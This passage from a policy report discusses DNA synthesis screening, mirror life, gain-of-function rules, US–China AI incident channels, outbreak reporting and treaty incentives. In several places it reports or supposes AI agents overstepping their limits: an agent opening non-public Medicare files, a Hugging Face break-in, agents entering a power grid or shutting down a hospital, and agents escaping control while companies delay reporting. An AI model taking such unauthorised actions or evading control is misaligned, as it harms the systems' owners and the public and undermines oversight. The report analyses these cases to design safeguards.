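*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) explains that in many poorer countries, suppliers often have no screening mandate because their governments haven't yet considered the issue, not because anyone opposes it. Free software and a model law may be enough for those governments, much as vaccines and kits were for countries that wanted to be rid of smallpox.

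### How many suppliers have to screen

Gammack fears that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work, which would make screening a weakest-link good. IFP disagrees, arguing that if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, any order could lead to an investigation, so even partial screening deters some people and exposes others.

A simple calculation shows when this is right. Suppose that suppliers who screen stop 90% of dangerous orders, that an attacker chooses suppliers at random and tries again after a refusal, and that half of all refusals lead to an arrest. If a share *c* of suppliers screen, each attempt meets a refusal with probability 0.9*c*, and the attacker's overall chance of success is

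(1 − 0.9*c*) / (1 − 0.45*c*).

| Share of suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why reporting matters as much as refusing, because without any arrests, refusals would only delay a persistent attacker. Each additional supplier that screens also adds more protection than the one before. Similarly, in IFP's more detailed model, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once 50–60% of companies screen. IFP's target for 2030 is more than 80%.

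If an attacker could identify a supplier that didn't screen, the weakest-link view would be correct again. IFP therefore prefers national laws to public lists of the companies that screen, because such laws make every supplier in a country a risk for the attacker.

IFP supports its case by citing LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so catching one prevents many thefts, whereas someone planning an engineered pandemic has to succeed only once. IFP's writers also work for a funder of screening, which gives them reason to be hopeful about it.

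Even in their model, the United States and Europe can't reach the target alone. If every American and EU supplier screened and no others did, coverage would be 36%. Adding every Chinese supplier would raise it to 69%, which is still too low. The consortium's 80% share of capacity doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker needs only one small supplier that doesn't screen. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. That count includes many suppliers that don't make gene-length DNA, and some suppliers may screen without saying so.

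Trade could spread the rules without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep American customers. IFP knows of at least one case, in which a German supplier bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. One case isn't much evidence, but any company that exports to American universities has this incentive. The incentive is much weaker for companies that sell mainly in their own country, as many Chinese suppliers may.

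### Machines and AI tools in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers let scientists make DNA in their own laboratories, so no supplier sees the order. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The EU proposal also covers these machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Governments have good reason to act while few of the machines exist, because building controls into new ones costs far less than adding them to thousands already in use.

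Some AI tools can now design proteins or whole viral genomes. A developer can leave dangerous pathogens out of a tool's training data, or keep the tool on its own servers and check who uses it. Neither precaution is certain to work, and the second is impossible once the developer has published the model's weights. Scientists also have good reasons to share such tools openly, so that others can test and improve them.

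Rules on access to biological AI tools are less developed than those on DNA. The EU proposal would create an advisory group to monitor the risks, and the UK government is still considering what laws it might need. IFP suggests a shared system of credentials, so that a scientist could prove their legitimacy once and then use both AI tools and DNA suppliers. The system would be most useful if several countries recognised the same credentials. Until then, checks on DNA offer some protection against misuse of the tools, because a design cannot cause harm until someone makes it.

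DNA screening may become less useful. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) acknowledges that technical advances could make it less reliable than hoped. Sentinel Bio has begun to look at other suppliers, such as companies that run experiments for clients. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

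Customer checks also work better against engineered pandemics than against unaligned AI. A DNA supplier is looking for a few dangerous people among thousands of honest ones. The closest equivalents in AI are chip makers and cloud companies, but their largest customers are the leading AI developers. Any of these developers could lose control of a system without meaning harm. OpenAI, for example, would have passed every check on its legitimacy before the Hugging Face break-in.

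### The warning about mirror life

Suppliers can ask whether a scientist has a legitimate purpose, but some experiments might be too dangerous whatever their purpose. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists from several countries warned in the journal *Science* about one such experiment, creating mirror life, which nobody has yet done.

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist of reversed molecules throughout and could reproduce.

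The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria would not affect it. If so, it could spread through the environment and kill on a vast scale. They thought that building one would take at least a decade and a lot of money. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, but they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

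People took their warning seriously partly because some of them had wanted to do the work. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been trying to build a mirror cell before she concluded that it was too dangerous.

Institutions have since taken up the idea, mostly through discussion. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, helped arrange international meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but the moratorium has no legal force. In July 2026 the UK government warned that major advances in mirror biology could have "dangerous consequences", but it promised only to study the subject with experts and industry.

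Some scientists who work on mirror molecules did not fully accept the warning. They thought the danger was too distant or uncertain to justify restrictions, and worried that a ban would come to cover useful chemistry. This disagreement has been milder than the one over experiments that make existing pathogens more dangerous.

### Fifteen years of argument over enhanced pathogens

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, announced that they had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Supporters said such work could show which natural strains to watch and help prepare vaccines. Critics replied that the benefits were small and that an accident could start a pandemic.

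A US advisory board first recommended withholding some of the details, then changed its mind. Leading influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind, and in 2017 it began considering them case by case. Scientists never agreed which experiments were worth the risk. The argument became more bitter after 2020, when some people blamed such research for COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed.

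The latest US policy, from July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy covers work on any biological agent if the work could produce certain harmful results, such as greater transmissibility, with potentially serious consequences for society. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. A project that might fall under the ban can receive federal money only after the institution, the funding agency and an independent body have reviewed it.

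A definition based on results is harder to evade than a list but also harder to apply, since scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce. Such a definition may cover a mirror bacterium, which no list would have included. The policy also forbids some projects with designated countries and institutions. This keeps American money out of laboratories the government doesn't trust, but it may also reduce American scientists' influence on how carefully those laboratories work.

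### Why mirror life was easier

Scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria had little to lose, because no laboratory had made one and few careers depended on trying. Chemists could still pursue most of the expected medical benefits by making mirror molecules directly. Influenza researchers, by contrast, already had laboratories, grants and results, and many believed that stopping their work would leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic.

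A ban on mirror bacteria also has a clearer boundary than a ban on enhancing pathogens. A bacterium either consists of mirror molecules or it doesn't. Ordinary virology can change how a pathogen spreads without anyone intending it, so a ban on enhancement has to separate dangerous experiments from routine ones, and scientists can argue about almost every case.

Timing also helped in the case of mirror life, because scientists who might have built the organism compared their views first. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend this as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. In 2011 the teams had finished their experiments before the wider debate began, so any restriction looked like a judgement on their work. COVID-19 then gave governments a reason to defend their own laboratories and accuse those of other countries.

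States also gain little from a mirror bacterium that would threaten their own people, crops and animals. Their position resembles an assurance game because almost none of them has a reason to create one first. Enhanced-pathogen research is different because a government may want to understand a threat before its rivals do.

The agreement on mirror life is still untested. Scientists will find restraint harder if the work becomes cheap, and they haven't yet settled which intermediate steps to avoid. If they stopped only at the final step, many laboratories would have the means to build a mirror bacterium, but stopping much earlier would mean giving up useful medicine. Funders and governments could adopt the narrowest rule, a ban on making the organism itself, now, while hardly anyone would have to abandon a project to comply.

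## Warning other countries and sharing evidence

Sharing information requires countries to give up less than even a narrow ban does. Governments can warn each other of accidents and compare evidence of danger while their companies and laboratories continue to work as before.

### What information can do

A warning gives other countries time to respond. If infections double every four days, a government that hides an outbreak for two weeks lets it grow about elevenfold (2³·⁵ ≈ 11). Technical details can help as much as the warning. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and within two days the American company Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design. Similarly, a country warning others about a swarm of AI agents could describe the software flaw the agents were exploiting, so that others could fix it before the agents arrived.

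Sharing information can also keep an accident from starting a conflict. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has warned that rival powers could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. Suppose Chinese officials discover that an American company's agents have broken into a power grid's computers, and they think there is a 30% chance that it was deliberate. Suppose also that the United States would send a notice after most accidents, but would send one as a cover story after only 10% of deliberate attacks. The table shows how the officials should revise their estimate.

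| | Chance of a deliberate attack, after a notice | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| US reports 80% of accidents | 5% | 66% |
| US reports 30% of accidents | 13% | 36% |

These numbers are only for illustration, but they show a drawback of a good channel. When a government usually reports its accidents, its silence about one looks hostile. If the American government fails to report an accident because it hasn't heard of it, the accident could therefore cause more alarm than if the channel had never existed.

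Evidence that both sides accept can also reduce their disagreement about the danger. In the two-player race described earlier, that could be enough to make both sides careful without a treaty. American and Chinese officials held very different views of the danger when they first met to discuss AI.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi authorised official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the public summaries were polite but that the talks produced no joint statement or project. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export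 controls.

The two delegations also had different purposes: China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America, which treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the American side came mainly to discuss security. Biden and Xi did agree that November on human control over nuclear weapons. But the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

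Interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Trump visited Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent expected discussions within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the governments still hadn't decided who would attend or where to meet, though China had made clear that it wanted technical rather than political talks.

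Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he kept chip export controls, which had dominated the talks in Geneva, out of the discussion. Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements together. They differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

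Bessent thought that Chinese officials had underestimated China's models. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that he cited an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is one American official's reading of Chinese opinion, but it fits the change in agenda. The September talks covered uncontrolled agents, a danger that the Chinese delegation had reportedly dismissed two years earlier.

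On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and reached their unwritten understanding on military decisions. After returning to Washington, Trump said they had also agreed on "joint guardrails". He didn't say what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

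### What should trigger a warning

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. Australia is a close American ally, so hostility between governments can't explain the delay. If a Chinese ministry had learned of a similar breach three months late, it might well have assumed it was deliberate.

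It is unclear whether the US and China would use the new channel to report such a case. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

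Outside experts have suggested different triggers for the planned US-China AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposed using it when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

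Karson and Koh set out a fuller proposal in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The next table applies the three triggers to two real cases and an imaginary one, as if each had happened between the United States and China.

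| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare files | Agent shuts down a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Arguably | Probably not | Probably |

The governments could use the emergency line only for grave events and report lesser ones at regular meetings. If they also used the line for minor intrusions, officials would receive many messages and might stop reading them carefully. But if they didn't report lesser events at all, other countries would miss early signs of trouble.

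### Sending and answering a notice

A government can't warn other countries about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo thought both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. California already has such a law, which gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Suppose a company takes ten days to notice that its agents have escaped and the full 15 days to report it, and officials take two more days to assess the report. The other country would then hear about the escape 27 days after it happened, even if officials called as soon as they finished their assessment.

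Karson and Koh would still start setting up the channel now, because good domestic reporting may take too long to build. They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and is the government's main contact with AI developers. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar channel for nuclear risks. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to suspend military contacts when relations worsen.

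The notice would contain only technical facts. After a case like the July break-in, it might cover which systems the agents had entered, how they got in, whether they were still active and how to block them. It would leave out who was to blame, and neither side would use the channel for intelligence or general arguments about AI policy. The two governments would use other channels to raise attacks that one had clearly carried out against the other, since this one is for dangers that both want to avoid.

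The recipient would have no obligation to act, but it would probably search its own networks for the same signs, warn the companies at risk and ask questions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, the news should reach both leaders quickly. Afterwards the two sides could review what had happened through a standing body like the one Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. That body would also agree on definitions, set notification procedures and exchange information routinely.

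The routine work matters because existing phone links between the United States and China have failed in emergencies. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after the United States bombed their embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. Officials who talk every month about minor incidents will know whom to call and may be more willing to answer. Godek and Elmgren's model for this work is an existing agreement on military safety at sea, under which officers from both countries meet regularly to discuss that narrow subject.

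### The case against talking

A notice about an accident can reveal useful information to a rival. If an American company reports how its AI agents escaped, Chinese intelligence learns something about an unreleased model's abilities, and information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Sharing test methods carries a similar risk, because a good test of whether a model can break into software is also useful for training a model to do it.

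Talks could also give a country that is behind time to catch up. It might demand looser chip controls as a condition of taking part, or ask its rival to put off new restrictions while the talks continue. Karson and Koh acknowledge that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials, for their part, naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

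So far the United States has given up very little for the talks. Chip controls were not up for negotiation in September, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A carefully written notice need not reveal much either. It can leave out how a company trained the model and how well it performs, and include only the signs of an intrusion, many of which the victim could find in its own records. Exchanging tests is harder to defend. Governments could begin with methods that researchers have already published, which would help them understand each other's results without giving away anything new.

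Some critics think the talks are too modest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn an effort to reduce risks into an arms control negotiation. McGuire thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. If so, the two governments might never open a channel if they waited to agree on limits, and they lose little by setting it up first.

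### Shared evidence about AI

Each warning concerns a single event, and governments that receive the same warning can disagree about how worried to be. Several international efforts are meant to give governments a common account of the evidence.

| Effort | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Governments and companies | Declarations and voluntary safety commitments |
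| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | Regular reviews of research on AI risks |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten members, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China | Joint tests of models and work on common methods |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from around the world | A first report, in summer 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | A first session, in Geneva in summer 2026 |

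At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration in which they acknowledged potentially catastrophic risks from AI and promised to cooperate on research. At the next one, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Later summits gave safety less prominence, and in Paris in 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

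The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, told China Daily that it was meant to give governments a shared evidence base, because they had faced many questions about AI with little consensus on the technical realities. Chinese researchers appear to use it. *China US launch AI dialogue* mentions an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, that cites the report on the risks of general-purpose AI. Another essay, from Tsinghua CISS, recommends the report's three categories (misuse by non-state actors, malfunction and systemic risks) for organising the talks with the United States.

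A common vocabulary helps officials define an "incident", but they may still disagree about how likely a disaster is. Even agreement on the science may not change what governments do. The UN's climate panel has given governments a shared account of global warming since 1990, but worldwide emissions have risen in most years since then. Evidence about AI might have more effect if it showed that a government's own AI systems could harm its country within a few years, because the government would then gain directly from being careful.

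The government institutes can produce more specific evidence by testing the same model and comparing results. If two countries measure an ability differently, they may disagree about whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold even when both are honest. China's absence limits what the network can do about this, which is one reason the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could be valuable.

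The UN efforts include China, which wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. But the United States is wary of that approach and objected to the scientific panel. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel's first report informed the Geneva session in the summer. Countries with no leading AI company probably gain most from this work, since they would otherwise depend on what American and Chinese developers choose to tell them.

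### The duty to report an outbreak

Rules for warning other countries about disease are much older and more precise than those for AI. The International Health Regulations, last rewritten in 2005, bind almost every country. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak against four criteria: whether it seriously affects public health, is unusual or unexpected, could well spread to other countries, and could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the outbreak meets any two, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and new types of human influenza.

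The duty applies whatever the source of the outbreak, so it covers engineered pathogens and laboratory accidents. Even if a government hasn't reported an outbreak, the WHO can follow up news reports and other unofficial information and ask the government to confirm them.

Governments still have a reason to stay quiet, because other countries often respond to reports of an outbreak with travel and trade bans. Reports of plague in India in 1994 led to cancelled flights and blocked exports, which cost the country close to $2 billion by some estimates. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating in Europe.

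A government may hide an outbreak if the help it would get for reporting is too small. Suppose that reporting would lead other countries to impose restrictions costing the government $500 million, but would also bring help worth $100 million, for a net loss of $400 million. If the government hides the outbreak, there is a 50% chance that the disease dies out unnoticed. Otherwise, other countries find out and impose the same restrictions, and the government loses another $200 million because the outbreak has grown, for a total of $700 million. Hiding therefore costs $350 million on average, which is $50 million less than reporting.

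| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $400 million | $350 million |
| Restrictions cost half as much | $150 million | $225 million |
| Chance of discovery rises to 80% | $400 million | $560 million |

A country has less to lose by being honest in the second and third cases. The regulations are meant to bring about the second by requiring countries to have scientific grounds for restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice, but they contain no penalty for countries that ignore this requirement. Better surveillance brings about the third. Laboratories in other countries can look for new pathogens in sewage or in samples from arriving travellers, and a government that expects them to find an outbreak has less to gain from hiding it.

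Surveillance is especially important for engineered pathogens because governments have more reasons to hide an outbreak. A government whose laboratory had leaked a pathogen would fear blame and demands for compensation as well as trade bans, and one with a secret weapons programme would be admitting to a crime by reporting the leak. After anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and that story lasted more than a decade. An AI company that has lost control of an agent has similar reasons to hide it, and the incident may be harder for others to detect, because a victim may never notice that someone has copied its files, whereas sick people eventually come to a hospital.

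Amendments to the International Health Regulations came into force in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. They also promise poorer countries more help with funding and access to medical products. That makes reporting outbreaks somewhat more attractive, but the amendments do little to discourage unjustified bans on travel and trade.

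### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Scientists need samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to design tests and vaccines. Countries that supply samples want some assurance that they will be able to get those tests and vaccines. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's network in 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would probably struggle to afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a framework, limited to influenza, in which manufacturers that use the network's samples contribute money and promise part of their output.

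The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and sequences quickly. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Sharing could then become an exchange that benefits both sides rather than a favour.

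Governments left the details to an annex, which they meant to finish by May 2026 but still hadn't finished in September. The agreement can't open for signature without the annex, so none of these promises is in force yet.

The dispute is mainly about who has to commit first. Many African and other developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts before they receive any material. They want these contracts to provide some benefits even between pandemics, such as licences to make the products locally. They also want to know who uses the sequences, since they can't claim a share from an anonymous user. European governments and others with large drug industries worry that heavy obligations would keep companies out and that requiring users to register would slow research. Each side fears that it will hand over what it has and get nothing back. Binding contracts are a reasonable way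 to solve this assurance problem if enough manufacturers will sign them.

The American withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect in January 2026, makes the bargain harder to complete. The United States had been the organisation's largest donor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. American officials had already left the negotiations on the agreement. American companies could still join the exchange voluntarily, but their government will not require it. The United States has also asked countries that receive its health aid to promise it samples directly. If many accept, American scientists will get early samples without the WHO, and poorer countries will have less to bargain with.

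Open access to sequences carries another risk when the pathogen is engineered. The sequence that lets Moderna design a vaccine in two days would also let someone else order the DNA and try to build the virus. Registering users would leave a record for investigators, and screening by DNA suppliers would make fast sharing safer. But the annex's negotiators have mostly argued about registration as a way to collect payment.

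## Getting states to join, comply and stay

The governments negotiating the Pandemic Agreement each want the others to commit first, and governments would hesitate in the same way over a treaty on AI or biology. Nobody can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, but the drafters can change what a state gains by joining and loses by staying out.

### Changing the payoffs

Governments can pay reluctant states to join a treaty, or restrict trade with those that don't. They can also agree that the treaty will take effect only once enough states have ratified it. To hold members to their promises, they can penalise violations and make leaving slow or disadvantageous.

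These tools work best together. Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to adopt safeguards. Adopting them costs a country 3 units and gives every country, including the adopter, 1 unit. If all ten adopt them, each is 7 units better off, but any one country could gain 2 more by staying out. Now suppose a treaty forbids its members to trade with outsiders, and trade between any two countries is worth 0.5 units to each. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' safeguards, which a country gets whether or not it joins.

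| Other countries in the treaty | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −3.5 | −3 |
| 7 | −3 | −3.5 |
| 9 | −2 | −4.5 |

A country benefits from joining only if at least seven others have joined, so no country wants to go first. A clause that delays the treaty until eight countries have ratified it solves this problem. Countries then lose nothing by ratifying early, and once the treaty takes effect, every country is better off inside it than outside.

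Threatening to cut off trade works only if the trade is valuable enough. If it were worth only 0.2 per pair of countries, even the last outsider would lose 2 by joining and 1.8 by staying out. A payment of slightly more than 0.2 would persuade it to join. The outsider must also believe the threat, even though members would lose trade too by carrying it out.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used all of these tools. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or import certain products that contained them. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined, and the protocol has phased out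 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. It had most of the same kinds of clauses but much weaker incentives.

| Tool | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | A fund for poorer members' extra costs | Poorer members could sell credits for cutting emissions but had no limits of their own |
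| Trade restrictions on outsiders | Yes, on the chemicals and some products | None |
| Minimum membership | 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption | 55 countries, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
| Penalty for a violation | Possible loss of trading rights and funding | Make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30% |
| Withdrawal | One year's notice, after four years | One year's notice, after three years |

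A country that exceeded its Kyoto Protocol limit by 100 million tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 million tonnes in the next period. But governments hadn't yet negotiated the limits for that period, so a violator could ask for a looser limit, refuse any limit or leave. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Its emissions were well above that level when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it left a year later without penalty. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it.

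The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols have almost identical withdrawal rules, but a country that left Montreal would have lost trade and perhaps funding, while one that left Kyoto faced little except embarrassment.

Kyoto also shows that a high minimum membership, while it protects early members, gives bargaining power to whichever state is needed last. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which used its position to bargain. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

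Montreal succeeded partly because of good design, but also because the ozone problem was easier to solve than climate change. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Greenhouse gases come from nearly all economic activity, so restricting trade over them would have cost Kyoto's members far more.

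### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a disaster can sometimes make countries comply with an agreement without the threat of penalties. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett explained that this happens if countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Any country that did less than its share would then cause the catastrophe for everyone, including itself.

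Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when the threshold is uncertain. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was exactly 150 chips in one version and equally likely to be anywhere within a range in the others. Before buying, the students announced non-binding pledges.

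An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is *W* chips wide, each chip bought within it lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W* to the buyer. Completing the group's effort is therefore in a student's own interest only if

15/*W* ≥ 0.95,

or *W* is no more than about 15.8. Beyond this dividing line, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the lower risk from one chip | What the ten groups achieved | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
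|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Depends on the others' purchases | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Four were sure to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | One lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

In every version, a group would have done best by buying enough chips to rule out disaster. Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, although the range grew by only ten chips. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported an earlier experiment in which uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had no such effect.

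Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, and estimates differ enormously. Research might narrow the range of estimates without making governments more cooperative. In the experiment, groups still failed when the range shrank from 100 chips to 20.

The dividing line also depends on what is at stake. If each student stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the formula would allow a range of about 32 chips, and the third and fourth rows would favour cooperation. Losing control of advanced AI could be far worse than any loss the students faced, so governments that took the risk seriously might cooperate despite great uncertainty. But they would also sacrifice far more through restraint if it meant giving up a strategic lead. If the loss and the net cost of a contribution both rise tenfold, the dividing line does not move.

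Engineered pandemics fit the experiment less well, because each careless laboratory adds some risk and there is probably no threshold number of them at which the danger suddenly begins.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when a threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need penalties like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A compute cap would set a definite limit, but exceeding it wouldn't automatically hurt the violator, so the agreement would have to include penalties.

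### Measuring what treaties achieve

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 more rigorous ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

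In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's institutions, was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman advise governments to be cautious about any new treaty outside trade that lacks enforcement.

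That advice counts against plans that rely only on declarations and inspections. Information about other countries can be enough to secure cooperation in an assurance game, but the review suggests that most treaties have faced harder problems. This doesn't prove that transparency is useless for AI, because many of the treaties concern how a government treats its own people, and learning that another government treats its people well gives a government no reason to do the same.

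The pooled numbers also can't show how large the effects were. The studies measured different things, such as pollution and child labour, so the researchers converted each result to a *z*-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A 20% improvement with a standard error of 10 points has a *z*-score of 2, and so does a 2% improvement with a standard error of 1 point. An average over many treaties can also hide an individual success such as the Montreal Protocol.

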